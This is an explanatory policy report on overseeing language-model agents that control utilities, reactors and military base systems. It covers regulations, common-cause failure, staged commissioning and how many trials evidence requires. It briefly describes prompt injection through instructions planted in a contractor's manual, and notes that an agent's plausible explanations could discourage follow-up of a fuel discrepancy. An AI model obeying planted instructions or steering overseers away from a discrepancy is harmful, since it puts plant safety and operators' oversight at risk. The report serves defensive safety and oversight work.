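The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees pipeline security. After a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel pipeline in May 2021, TSA issued security directives to the pipeline operators it considers critical. The directives require these operators to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 24 hours, control access, monitor their systems, and separate OT from office IT so that the pipeline can keep running safely if the office network is compromised.

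Since 2022, TSA's pipeline directives have mostly set outcomes and left the methods to a plan that each operator writes and TSA approves. They do not mention language-model agents or forbid cloud connections. An operator that wanted to give a cloud agent write access would have to show in its plan how the pipeline would stay isolated if the vendor's network failed or was compromised. This is close to what the 100-series would require of utilities. But the directives cover only the operators TSA has notified, and they are temporary, so TSA has had to keep renewing them. It proposed permanent rules in November 2024.

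Binding federal rules are weakest for water systems. Under a 2018 law, drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including those to computers and automated controls, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to EPA every five years that they have done both. The law does not set minimum protections for PLCs. In March 2023, EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and two water associations sued.

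If the town with the tank has 3,000 residents, even the duty to assess does not apply. No federal cybersecurity rule would stop the town from connecting a cloud agent directly to its pump. Certification rules may constrain the town more. Under EPA's guidelines for state programmes, staff who make process-control decisions affecting public health should hold a certificate. Letting an agent change a chlorine dose on its own could conflict with a state's version of that rule, although the guidelines were written for people and do not mention software.

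Reporting rules for cyber incidents overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. An agent makes these deadlines harder to meet because its owner may first have to work out whether a strange command was a mistake or an attack.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system as well as access to the network. Under its AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must manage risks, test accuracy, keep technical documents and design the system for human oversight. The organisation using it must assign competent people to oversee it and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

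The Act's definition of a safety component includes a component whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components in critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One example it gives is a system that monitors water pressure. An agent that only monitors pressure and raises alarms could therefore be high-risk even without write access. The voltage agent is harder to classify because its purpose might be to reduce energy losses, but a bad setting could damage equipment or contribute to a blackout.

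These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. High-risk systems already in use by then generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. If a vendor replaces an agent's model every few months, the agent's owner may soon have to decide whether an update counts as such a change.

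## How nuclear regulators have handled digital control

Nuclear regulators spent decades deciding how far to trust software in the systems that shut a reactor down. In January, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026), which licenses the country's reactors, reported that much of the operating fleet still relies on analogue controls, which use electrical circuits instead of programs. Regulators have been cautious mainly because identical copies of a program can all fail at once.

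### Why four copies can be no safer than one

A reactor's protection system usually has several channels, each with its own sensors and logic. Suppose there are four, and the reactor shuts down when at least two of them call for it. Each channel fails to respond in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, the protection fails only when three or four channels fail together, which has a probability of

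4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

or 1 in 250 million. Worn relays and broken sensors roughly fit this assumption because they tend to fail at different times. Software does not wear out. A programming mistake is present from the first day, and when conditions expose it, every channel running the same program on similar readings makes the same mistake.

| Arrangement | How often the protection fails in an emergency |
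|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four channels that fail independently | 1 in 250 million |
| Four channels with one shared software fault | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same four, plus a different backup that fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |

Adding a fifth copy of the program would not help, but adding a backup ten times less reliable than a single channel would cut failures a hundredfold. Even if only 1% of each channel's failures came from the shared software, the protection would fail about 2,500 times as often as it would with independent channels.

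The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides its staff's reviews of digital systems, describes a common-cause failure as one in which several systems, usually identical, fail because of one shared cause. Such a failure can stop the protection from acting, or make equipment act when nothing is wrong. Diversity means doing a safety job in different ways, for instance with equipment of another design or by measuring another quantity. Defence in depth means having successive layers of protection.

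The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission says in its guidance that nobody can fully test most digital systems because they have too many ways to fail. For example, four sensors with 4,096 possible readings each can produce about 280 trillion combinations, which would take almost nine years to test at a million per second. Any values the software stores from earlier readings would add more cases.

Copies of a language model have the same weakness. Taking the most common of ten answers, as in the Yokohama office trial, reduces random variation but can't correct a misunderstanding that all ten share.

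### US policy since 1993

In 1969, before protection systems used much software, US regulators asked reactor manufacturers to look for common-cause failures. Federal design criteria from 1971 require diversity "to the extent practical". They also require two independent ways of controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different principles.

In 1993, the NRC's commissioners adopted a policy for digital systems, which the agency's staff describe in NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022). An applicant had to:

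1. Assess the plant's diversity and defence in depth.
2. Analyse each possible common-cause failure in combination with each event in the plant's accident analysis.
3. Provide a different means of protection if such a failure could disable a safety function.
4. Keep independent displays and controls in the main control room, so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand.

The commissioners considered these failures less likely than the events a plant must be designed to withstand, so they let applicants analyse them with realistic assumptions instead of worst-case ones. The backup did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment if it was good enough to do its job. The commissioners called some of the staff's detailed demands for the manual controls, such as fixed wiring, "highly prescriptive" and treated them as general guidance.

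NRC staff turned the policy into review instructions in Branch Technical Position 7-19, which they have revised several times. The eighth revision, in January 2021, matched the depth of the review to the system's importance for safety. But if a common-cause failure could disable a major safety function, the applicant still needed a backup unlikely to fail for the same reason, even if the failure would add little to the plant's overall risk.

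In August 2022, NRC staff asked the commissioners to allow risk-informed arguments, which are based on how much a failure would raise the risk of an accident such as core damage. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with edits. An applicant may now argue that a failure would add little risk, or that measures other than diversity address it adequately. If the failure is significant and the applicant does not show that the other measures are adequate, NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* still requires a diverse backup. Applicants can also propose an alternative to the independent manual controls if the plant would be as safe without them.

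For the most important safety systems, the staff still would not accept a calculation that good design had made a shared software failure improbable, because there was too little experience to estimate the probability. The applicant can instead assume a pessimistic probability and calculate how much the plant's risk would rise. Owners of language-model agents have even less experience, so they have at least as much reason to distrust a supplier's estimate of how rarely its agent fails.

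### Three years and three months at Limerick

A review can take more than three years, as it did at Limerick, a plant with two reactors in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation, applied on 26 September 2022 to replace several analogue safety systems with one digital system. The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) records the approval on 2 January 2026 and lists 30 supplementary letters from the company. One of these letters corrected the company's own mistake, replacing the entire application because Constellation had put proprietary information in the parts meant for the public.

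Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the whole modernisation project, including licensing, at $167 million. Workers will install the equipment in phases during upcoming refuelling outages. Before Unit 1 restarts with the new system, the company must finish checking that critical hardware can withstand earthquakes, the conditions inside the plant and electromagnetic interference.

Digital Journal reports that the Oconee plant in the US received a licence for digital protection in 2010, before Limerick did. But the NRC calls Limerick the first operating plant with permission to replace multiple analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Combining the systems makes common-cause failure more important, because functions that once had separate equipment may now share a fault.

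The NRC took about two years to approve digital control for even a very small reactor. Purdue University applied in February 2017 to convert PUR-1, a research reactor rated at 12 kilowatts of heat, and the NRC approved the change in April 2019, according to POWER's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License*.

### What regulators have published about AI

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) set out a scale of AI autonomy. The table gives the levels as the International Atomic Energy Agency explains them in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025). The examples on the right are illustrations.

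| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People, without AI | An engineer searches the maintenance records |
| 1 | People, with AI assistance | A model finds the relevant records |
| 2 | People, with AI augmenting their decisions | A model compares possible repairs and recommends one |
| 3 | The machine, under human supervision | An agent adjusts a pump while an operator watches |
| 4 | The machine, with no human intervention | An agent adjusts the pump alone |

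An advisory agent would be Level 1 or 2, and a constrained autonomous one Level 3 or 4. The scale describes who makes a decision but not how much harm a bad decision could do. An agent that schedules office cleaning and one that moves control rods could both be Level 3, so an owner also has to consider what the agent can change.

In September 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts published a joint paper of guiding principles for the safe and secure use of AI in nuclear applications. The following month, the NRC completed a review of gaps in its own rules. An NRC data scientist said the review had found existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the review found the guides on safety-related software adequate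 for AI, though they might need additions.

The NRC discussed these gaps at a public workshop in September 2025. It held another in September 2026 on technical and regulatory questions, according to its page *Super Intelligence* (2026), so titled because an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Workshops and principles can guide an applicant, but they do not specify the tests a language model would have to pass before it could control reactor equipment.

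The IAEA is leaving safety and security to a separate publication, but its report does describe why language models are hard to assess. Most users have to start from a model that somebody else has trained, so they know less about its training data and find its behaviour harder to predict. The agency also expects a model to perform worse the further a plant's conditions are from those in the training data. Serious accidents are rare, so a model would have little real data on the situations where its answers matter most.

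### What nuclear plants use today

Language models at US nuclear plants mostly help staff with documents. Atomic Canyon, a California company, launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August 2026. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) says NIVA helps plant operators find information in huge document collections. The company's assistants went through six months of trials before the launch, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. A competitor, Nuclearn, sells tools that search records and help prepare regulatory paperwork.

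IEEE Spectrum reported in October that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received offers to adopt AI this year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine as saying that the NIVA and Nuclearn models report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

Some other kinds of AI inform operations more directly. The IAEA describes a model, trained on plant data and constrained by physics, that predicts how much moisture the steam will carry out of a boiling water reactor. Too much moisture can damage the turbine and expose workers to more radiation. Staff use the predictions to plan refuelling and schedule operations, but the model does not control any equipment.

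Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI directly controlled the power of PUR-1, a reactor in Indiana. The experiment linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. A reinforcement-learning model, not a language model, helped calculate how to move an auxiliary control rod to keep the power steady. Nobody on site moved the control rods by hand during these adjustments. The reactor's own safety systems stayed in full control throughout and could override the model.

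The experiment shows that remote AI control of a reactor is technically possible, but it is weak evidence about power stations. Each of Limerick's reactors is licensed to produce 3,515 megawatts of heat, almost 300,000 times PUR-1's rating, so a mistake there could have far worse consequences.

Larson (2026), in *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, reports that Microsoft and the US Department of Energy are using AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that a scientist from the department presented a vision of power plants run by AI at an IAEA symposium in December 2025.

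### How well the precedent fits agents

The most useful practice an owner can adopt from nuclear regulation is to assume that the software will fail and work out what would then happen to the plant. This doesn't require an estimate of how often the software fails, which would be unreliable for a language model.

US design criteria require a reactor's protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the controls that regulate the nuclear reaction, such as an accidental withdrawal of control rods. An agent that could do nothing worse than a malfunction engineers had already analysed would add no new kind of accident, though it might cause the known ones more often. But an agent with several tools could move several controls at once, which an analysis of single malfunctions would not cover. Its owner would have to analyse the combinations or limit the agent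 to moving one control at a time.

The nuclear regulators' requirement for a backup that works differently from the main system also applies well to language-model agents. The float switch at the town's tank, wired to the pump's power supply, would meet it. Operators need independent displays and manual controls as well, because an agent's summaries should not be their only view of the plant.

Critics of the precedent can point to the benefits lost through delay. Limerick's reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, so the older one has run for about 40 years. NRC staff say that digital technology increases reliability and has safety benefits. By keeping analogue equipment in service, the industry gave up some of those benefits to avoid a kind of failure whose probability nobody could estimate, so it is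 hard to say whether the caution made plants safer overall. Plant owners also contributed to the delay, because they were reluctant to be the first to try a new review process for such an important system.

The process would be even harder to apply to a language model. Engineers can write down what a protection program must do and check its code against each requirement, but a language model has no comparable code for its decisions. Models also change much faster than reviews proceed. Constellation applied before ChatGPT was released and received approval more than three years later, so a model frozen at the time of the application would have been out of date by then.

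Diversity is also difficult to establish between two language models, because models from different companies may have learned the same error from the same public documents. Even for conventional software, the NRC warns that one published method for scoring diversity has not been benchmarked and that applicants should not rely on it alone. An owner can avoid this difficulty by choosing a backup that contains no language model.

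The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for less evidence when a system matters less to safety. A water company can do the same for an agent that only searches documents or makes small setpoint changes within analysed limits, so it does not need a three-year review for every agent. The case for nuclear-style caution is much stronger for an agent inside a protection system.

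## Control systems on military installations

A military base has most of the utilities of a small town, including power lines, water pumps, fuel tanks, boilers and fire alarms. The US Department of Defense calls the networks that run them facility-related control systems. The Department of the Air Force's rules, *Civil Engineer Control Systems Cybersecurity* (August 2026), also cover runway lights, ice detectors and the gear that stops an aircraft on the runway, but not the control systems inside weapons. An agent connected to a base's cooling or water would work on fairly ordinary equipment, but a wrong setting could stop a military operation.

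### How a cooling fault reaches a radar screen

Suppose a radar station sends its signals to a computer room, where software turns them into a picture for air-defence operators. If a valve in the room's chilled-water pipe sticks shut, the room warms until the computers switch off, and the operators lose the picture even though the radar still works.

The time available depends on how much heat the room can absorb. If the computers give off heat at a rate *P*, and warming the room and its contents by one degree takes an amount of heat *C*, the time before they switch off is roughly

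*t* = *C* · (shutdown temperature − normal temperature) / *P*

With *P* at 100 kilowatts, *C* at 10 megajoules per degree, a normal temperature of 18 °C and a shutdown at 36 °C, the operators have 30 minutes. *UFC 4-010-06* (2023), the US military's design rules for these systems, uses the same figure as an example of how long a server room might last without cooling. An office could remain in use for hours without cooling.

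Suppose an agent raises the room's setpoint to 24 °C to save energy. The computers run normally and no alarm sounds, but the time available falls to 20 minutes. If a technician needs 25 minutes to reach the valve and open it by hand, the agent has removed the protection that the technician provided.

The change could also make the system's security rating wrong. Under UFC 4-010-06, a control system has separate impact ratings of low, moderate or high for leaked information, unauthorised changes and unavailability. Designers who lack an official rating can estimate one from the importance of the mission and how much the mission depends on the control system. The rating can be lower if staff can restore cooling before the mission fails, so a slower repair or a warmer room can make that lower rating wrong.

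To address this hazard, the design rules say that a critical room that must stay at 65 °F (18 °C) all year should have no setpoint that anyone can change over the network. UFC 4-010-06 also suggests a separate air conditioner that starts from its own thermostat, and tells designers not to rely on an operator to start a backup. When several units share the load, the system must report the loss of any one of them, because the others will increase their output and mask the failure.

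### Who owns the pumps and wires

The radar's electricity may pass through equipment run by several organisations. Most US bases buy their power from the civilian grid. At many, the military has also transferred the base's own wires or pipes to a private company or local utility under a long contract, an arrangement called utilities privatisation. The base's engineers may run the chillers, while another defence agency runs the computers they cool.

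An agent working for one owner can therefore harm another without either owner noticing at first. For example, the engineers' agent might raise the temperature of the whole base's chilled water to save energy, which is sensible for offices, without any record that one building's computers depend on the colder water.

The Air Force requires contracts for privatised utilities to include a clause on protecting defence information and reporting cyber incidents, along with other security standards. These terms give the base some influence over the utility company's computers, but the duty to report incidents doesn't require the company to ask before connecting an agent. A base that wants to approve such connections should put that requirement in the contract. It can't rely on NERC's rules instead, because they exclude distribution, and a base's local wires usually count as distribution.

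The Defense Department's inspector general found that the Navy had made minimal progress in fixing known cyber weaknesses because it had not clearly established who owned the affected equipment and control systems (DoD OIG, 2025). The audit's recommendation to establish ownership and responsibility for the risk is still on the DoD OIG list of open recommendations. Until someone does so, nobody can properly approve an agent's write access, because nobody clearly has the authority to accept the risk.

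DoW OIG's *Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in May, follows up on earlier security assessments at five of 29 bases. The inspector general's auditors found that the Air Force had fixed some of the weaknesses, but all five bases lacked staff with the expertise to fix the rest. Officials had also failed to tell most of the other organisations with control systems on the bases about weaknesses in their equipment. The Air Force agreed to set up a notification process by the end of 2026.

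A shortage of experts makes an agent attractive but leaves few people to check its work. An installation in that situation is safer using the agent to search manuals and match equipment lists against known weaknesses, while staff make any changes to the control systems.

### Old equipment and incomplete lists

An agent also needs an accurate list of what it is connected to. The Air Force requires each base to update its inventory of control systems at least once a year, including every device's network address, software version and location. The Army is still compiling some of its lists. ExecutiveGov reports that Army contractors have covered more than 40 million square feet of buildings and recorded nearly 10,000 devices for the Army Reserve alone.

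Buildings on military installations are often in poor repair. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) puts the military's maintenance backlog at $285 billion in fiscal year 2025. The services have been funding about 80% of their maintenance needs, against a goal of 90%. These figures cover whole facilities and do not measure the age of control equipment. Worn valves and drifting sensors do, however, make an agent's job harder.

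In 2015, Military Times reported a GAO finding that most Navy and Marine Corps industrial control systems had very little protection against cyberattack. The finding is too old to describe today's bases, but equipment that lasts 10 to 15 years may still date from that period.

### Permission to operate

A US military control system needs an authority to operate. An authorising official grants or refuses it after deciding whether the needs of the mission justify accepting the remaining cyber risk. Following UFC 4-010-06 makes approval more likely but does not guarantee it. According to the rules, the official may not understand a control system in detail, so its designer has to explain how it works. Adding a language-model agent would make this harder because the designer of a chiller system, for example, and the model's supplier may know little about each other's technology.

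The Air Force's rules do not need to name language models to restrict them.

| Air Force rule | What it would mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| A system needs an authorisation decision before it begins operating | Adding an agent to an approved system is a design change that needs its own approval |
| Commercial internet connections need the authorising official's approval and a departmental waiver | A model in a commercial cloud would need both if it used such a connection |
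| Contracts must bar vendors from connecting their laptops or the cloud for maintenance | The vendor could not repair the agent from its own cloud |
| Remote maintenance is a last resort, with written approval and a time limit | A permanent remote connection for maintenance would not qualify |
| Critical buildings must be able to run in manual override | Staff must be able to keep the cooling on without the agent |

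The Air Force tells bases to test software patches before relying on them but does not expect them to buy separate test systems. This may work for a patch the vendor has already tried on identical equipment. But an agent's behaviour depends on the particular base, so its owner would also need a test system or a good simulation.

UFC 4-010-06 warns that, for every system, there is a point where another security requirement raises the total risk. Its example is a fire alarm panel that has to accept military identity cards. Such a panel probably does not exist, and a custom-built one would be harder to install and maintain, so the alarm might become less reliable. The document also advises caution about complex control strategies, because they need more sensors and more upkeep. The benefits of an energy-saving agent have to justify any extra sensors and upkeep it requires.

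Designers should check which edition of the rules applies to their project. One copy of the October 2023 edition, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (2023), is stamped "cancelled", but a Whole Building Design Guide page lists it as active. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Design and Construction of Control Systems* (2026) cited that edition in February, and the Air Force cited it in August.

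### Connecting a critical building

A base usually has one central system that monitors hundreds of ordinary buildings and a few critical ones. Securing the whole system to the standard of its most critical building is expensive, so UFC 4-010-06 describes ways to let the central system monitor a critical building without being able to control it freely.

| Connection | What can pass | Main weakness |
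|---|---|---|
| Hardwired signals | Only the signals that have their own wires | Every signal needs extra hardware |
| Gateway | Selected values, copied between two separate networks | A software flaw could let an intruder take it over |
| Firewall | Permitted messages on a shared connection | Few products can filter individual control commands |
| Data diode (unidirectional gateway) | Readings out of the building, and nothing in | The building cannot confirm that a reading arrived |

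The design rules recommend hardwired signals for critical buildings. In their example, a generator sends a few readings to the central system and receives one signal, "request to start". The generator's own controller decides whether to start it and measures the incoming power, so the generator starts in a blackout even if the network has failed.

An agent could use the same connection. It could only make the request or withdraw it, no matter what text it had read or who had taken control of it. The local controller would still need to limit how often it accepts requests. For a part of the base where an agent only looks for failing pumps, a data diode would be safer.

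### Zero trust

Military networks are also moving towards zero trust, a security model in which users and devices must keep proving their identity even once inside the network. *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, from the Department of War's chief information officer, adapts the model to control systems because ordinary IT methods can be "ineffective and potentially dangerous" there. MeriTalk counts 105 activities in the guidance, 84 at the minimum level and 21 at an advanced one. Owners can drop an activity that does not suit their system if they document the reason.

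The guidance applies to ordinary power, water and building systems on bases. It does not cover the control equipment inside weapons or defence critical infrastructure (assets whose loss would cripple a mission). The department plans to issue separate guidance for these.

Adoption of zero trust is at an early stage. In July 2025 the department told its components to reach the minimum level on control systems as well as IT, but the Air Force's August 2026 rules still describe pilot projects and encourage engineers to study the subject "in anticipation of official guidance". CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) provides joint guidance from several departments for civilian owners.

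Zero trust would help contain an agent that an intruder had hijacked, because access to one chiller would not give access to the rest of the base. It would not have kept the computer room from getting warmer, because an authorized agent sent a permitted value from the correct account.

### Base microgrids and what "AI" means in them

Many bases are preparing to run without the civilian grid. The Army aims to supply its critical missions with energy and water for 14 days. Some bases have their own microgrids, such as the one at Marine Corps Air Station Miramar in California, which uses landfill gas, solar power, diesel and natural gas.

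The frequency of a small power system disconnected from the main grid can fall too quickly for anything but local automatic controls to respond. Suppose its generators have an inertia constant of 1 second and a fifth of the supply fails. The formula used earlier for the large grid gives an initial fall of 0.2 × 60 / (2 × 1) = 6 Hz per second, so the frequency drops below 59.5 Hz in less than a tenth of a second.

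Slower decisions, such as how to make the fuel last, leave room for other software. Suppose a base has enough diesel to supply 2 megawatts for 14 days. Three kinds of program could help, and a supplier might sell any of them as AI:

- A forecasting program predicts how much solar power the base will get. If solar supplies a quarter of the energy, the fuel lasts 18.7 days. If it supplies only a tenth, the fuel lasts 15.6 days, so an error in the forecast could cost three days.
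- An optimiser calculates which generators to run, and when to charge the batteries, to use the least fuel.
- A language-model agent could read a mechanic's note that one generator is unsafe, then tell the optimiser to leave it out.

Software can forecast, optimise and predict when a pump will fail without a language model, so a contract for any of these is not evidence that a language-model agent has run a base's power supply. The simulated home and office trials described earlier are not evidence of this either. A buyer should ask which program sends the commands, which commands need approval, and what the microgrid does when that program stops.

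An agent would be particularly unsuited to deciding who gets electrical power. UFC 4-010-06 notes that a building's occupants may not know how important their mission is and "frequently overstate their own importance". If an agent allocated power based on their messages, the most insistent unit could get power first. Instead, the base commander can approve a list of priorities in advance for fixed software to follow.

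Bases must also be able to perform a black start, which means restarting their power without an outside supply. Staff start one generator, then connect buildings in small groups so that the sudden demand does not stall it. Air conditioners make this harder because they all run at once after a long outage. An agent running on a server in one of those buildings cannot help until the power is back, and a cloud model also needs a working network. Staff must therefore be able to complete the black start using local controls and printed instructions. The services test their preparations by cutting bases off from the grid, and any base with an agent should run this test with the agent switched off.

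### The Red Hill fuel leaks

Ordinary mistakes on a base can cause lasting harm even when no enemy or AI is involved. The Red Hill fuel depot in Hawaii had 20 large underground tanks, built during the Second World War about 100 feet above a source of drinking water. In an investigation released in June 2022, the Navy traced the contamination of that water to two accidents more than six months apart.

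On 6 May 2021, operators moving jet fuel between tanks did not follow the correct valve sequence. A pressure surge broke two pipe joints, and fuel spilled into a tunnel. The fire-suppression system's pumps then moved most of it, up to about 20,000 gallons, into a plastic pipe meant to carry away used firefighting foam. The Navy initially estimated the spill at about 1,600 gallons, and the rest stayed in the pipe.

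The pipe sagged under the weight of the fuel. On 20 November, a worker driving a small train through the tunnel struck one of the pipe's valves, and the fuel poured out. Some reached a well supplying a water system used by about 93,000 people. Families fell ill and thousands left their homes. In March 2022, the defence secretary ordered the depot to close permanently.

Each valve movement in May was an ordinary operation, so a validator would have needed to check the order of the movements and the pressure on both sides of each valve.

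A second check could have exposed the missing fuel by comparing the amount that left one tank with the amount that arrived in another or remained in the pipes between them. In a tank 100 feet wide, 20,000 gallons is about 4 inches of depth, enough for a good gauge to detect. An agent could make this comparison after every transfer without authority to move fuel. But somebody would have to follow up any discrepancy, and they might be less likely to do so if the agent offered a plausible explanation, such as fuel still in the pipes.

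The accident also spread from one system to another. An error in the fuel system sent fuel into the fire system, and damage to the fire system then let the fuel contaminate the water. A hazard review for an agent that controls fuel valves therefore has to include nearby drains, pumps and wells, even if the agent is not connected to them.

### Secrecy, enemies and wartime orders

Outsiders can check less on a base than at a civilian plant. The public version of the Air Force audit omits how many weaknesses the auditors examined and how many remained, so readers cannot calculate what share the bases had fixed. Lists of critical buildings are often classified. An agent that decides which buildings to cool first may need such a list, which would rule out most commercial cloud services and many outside testers. The vendor might not be allowed to see records of its own agent's failures. A base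 in this position needs cleared reviewers who are independent of both the vendor and the unit that wants the agent.

The secrecy is justified because hostile states look for these weaknesses. DoW OIG cites warnings from US agencies since June 2025 that hackers linked to Iran were aggressively targeting critical infrastructure, including outdated software with known flaws. UFC 4-010-06 tells designers to expect attempts to plant malware during a building's construction. Attackers could also use prompt injection, planting instructions in a contractor's manual that may have no effect until an agent reads them years later. Tests that use only accidental errors would miss this, so the base also needs testers who try to mislead the agent.

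Risks that are unacceptable in peacetime can also be worth taking in war. Some military equipment has a "battle short" switch, which overrides protective devices so that the equipment keeps running in combat, even if it may destroy itself. UFC 4-010-06 likewise states that after a safe shutdown, a system may have to resume in a degraded state when the mission outweighs a manageable risk. During an attack, a commander might reasonably run a chiller for an hour past the point where it would normally trip, to keep the radar working.

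An agent should not be able to make that decision or carry it out. From a typed order to keep the radar running "whatever happens", it cannot tell whether the commander has considered a burst pipe or the technicians standing beside it. An intruder could also have typed the order. If the base needs an override, it can be a physical switch at the equipment, operated by a named person who can see who is in the room.

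## Connecting, supervising and removing an agent

Once an agent has passed its reviews, an owner can connect it to a running plant in stages, giving it more authority only when the evidence supports it and taking authority away when it doesn't.

### Five stages of commissioning

| Stage | What the agent can affect | Evidence for moving up | Reasons to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Nothing | Acceptable proposals for past faults and for quiet days | None, as this is the first stage |
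| Hardware in the loop | A spare controller | Correct behaviour when messages arrive late or not at all | A failure that needs a new prompt or tool |
| Live data without write access | Nothing | No harmful proposals across all seasons and operating modes | A harmful proposal |
| Approved actions | Equipment, after a person agrees | Good results, and operators who catch planted errors | A harmful command that somebody approved |
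| Bounded autonomy | Listed settings within an envelope | To widen the envelope, no more trips or alarms than before | An unexplained trip or a new model version |

In offline replay, engineers give the agent the plant's past readings, alarms and maintenance notes up to a chosen moment and record what it proposes. They have to leave out anything staff wrote later, such as a repair note that names the cause of the fault, or the agent will look better than it is. Replay can test single decisions but not sequences. If the agent would have started a pump at 2 o'clock and the operators did not, the recorded tank level after 2 o'clock doesn't show what would have happened with the pump running.

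Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces the recording with a simulation wired to a spare PLC, which runs the plant's real program. Engineers can see whether that program overwrites the agent's commands. They can also unplug the network halfway through a sequence, or stop the agent just after it has opened a valve. The simulation should keep running while the language model works, because a pause would hide the effects of delay. A spare PLC is essential because a bad write can ruin a controller, as one did in Forescout's test.

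The third stage is the shadow trial described earlier for power grids. Operators should not see the agent's proposals at first, because they may start to follow them, and engineers could then no longer compare the agent's choices with independent human ones.

When the agent moves on to actions that operators must approve, a high approval rate is hard to interpret, because operators who accept 99% of proposals may have a very good agent or may have stopped reading the proposals. The next stage, bounded autonomy, can begin with a single setpoint, during the day, with an engineer on site.

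Before the first stage begins, the owner should write down the reasons for returning the agent to an earlier stage, because people who have spent a year on a project tend to excuse its first serious error. The move back can be partial. An agent that chose a bad time to start a pump could lose permission to start it but keep permission to adjust the tank's setpoint.

### How many clean trials are enough

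Suppose an agent takes a wrong action with probability *p* on each decision. The chance of *n* decisions in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, engineers can reject any value of *p* that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is

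*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Engineers need about 30,000 trials without a wrong action to show that an agent takes fewer than 1 wrong action in 10,000 decisions. At one decision an hour, those trials take 3.4 years. At that pace, an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would still take a wrong action almost once a year.

A single error makes the test much longer, unless engineers change the agent and start counting again from zero.

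| Errors seen | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Time at one decision an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 | About 47,400 | 5.4 years |
| 2 | About 63,000 | 7.2 years |

The rule assumes independent trials, but successive hours at a plant are rarely independent. If conditions at the tank change only once a day, 30,000 hourly decisions amount to about 1,250 separate trials, and the bound rises to 1 in 400. An agent that decided every five minutes would make 30,000 decisions in 104 days, but those days might all fall in one mild summer.

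Trials also have to represent the conditions in which the agent will work. Suppose a dangerous combination, such as a failed pump during a storm, is present for one hour in 1,000. Then 30,000 one-hour trials would include it about 30 times. Even if the agent handled all 30 cases correctly, it could be wrong in up to a tenth of similar ones. If engineers simulated the combination 300 times and the agent handled every case correctly, that figure would fall to 1%, but only for storms that resemble the simulated ones. Engineers can't simulate a combination that nobody has thought of, so they have no evidence of how the agent would handle it.

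A model update weakens the evidence further, because the earlier trials tested a different model. If the vendor updates the model every month, each version completes about 730 hourly trials, enough to show only that it errs less than about once in 240 decisions. Engineers can save some work by running the new version on the old version's recorded cases and studying those where the outputs differ. This may reveal new mistakes, but it cannot test conditions outside both versions' trials.

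Someone also has to judge whether the agent made a mistake in each trial. At two minutes per trial, reviewing 30,000 trials takes 1,000 hours. Software can check for exceeded limits much faster, but it will miss a command that was permitted but unwise.

Short tests are still useful for rejecting bad agents. An agent that errs once in 50 decisions has only a 0.2% chance of passing 300 trials without an error. To guard against much rarer errors, an owner must rely mainly on the operating envelope and on independent protection, whose behaviour engineers can analyse without waiting years.

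### The joint guidance of December 2025

The fullest official advice on this process is the joint guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and their partner agencies. Following it is voluntary. It has four principles:

1. Understand AI: owners learn its particular risks, find out how the vendor developed the system, and train their staff.
2. Consider its use in OT: owners first ask whether an established technology would do the job, then settle who controls the data and who can switch AI features off.
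3. Establish governance and assurance: owners assign responsibilities, test the system and decide when to fall back on equipment without AI.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices: owners monitor the system, keep people in the loop and plan for its failure.

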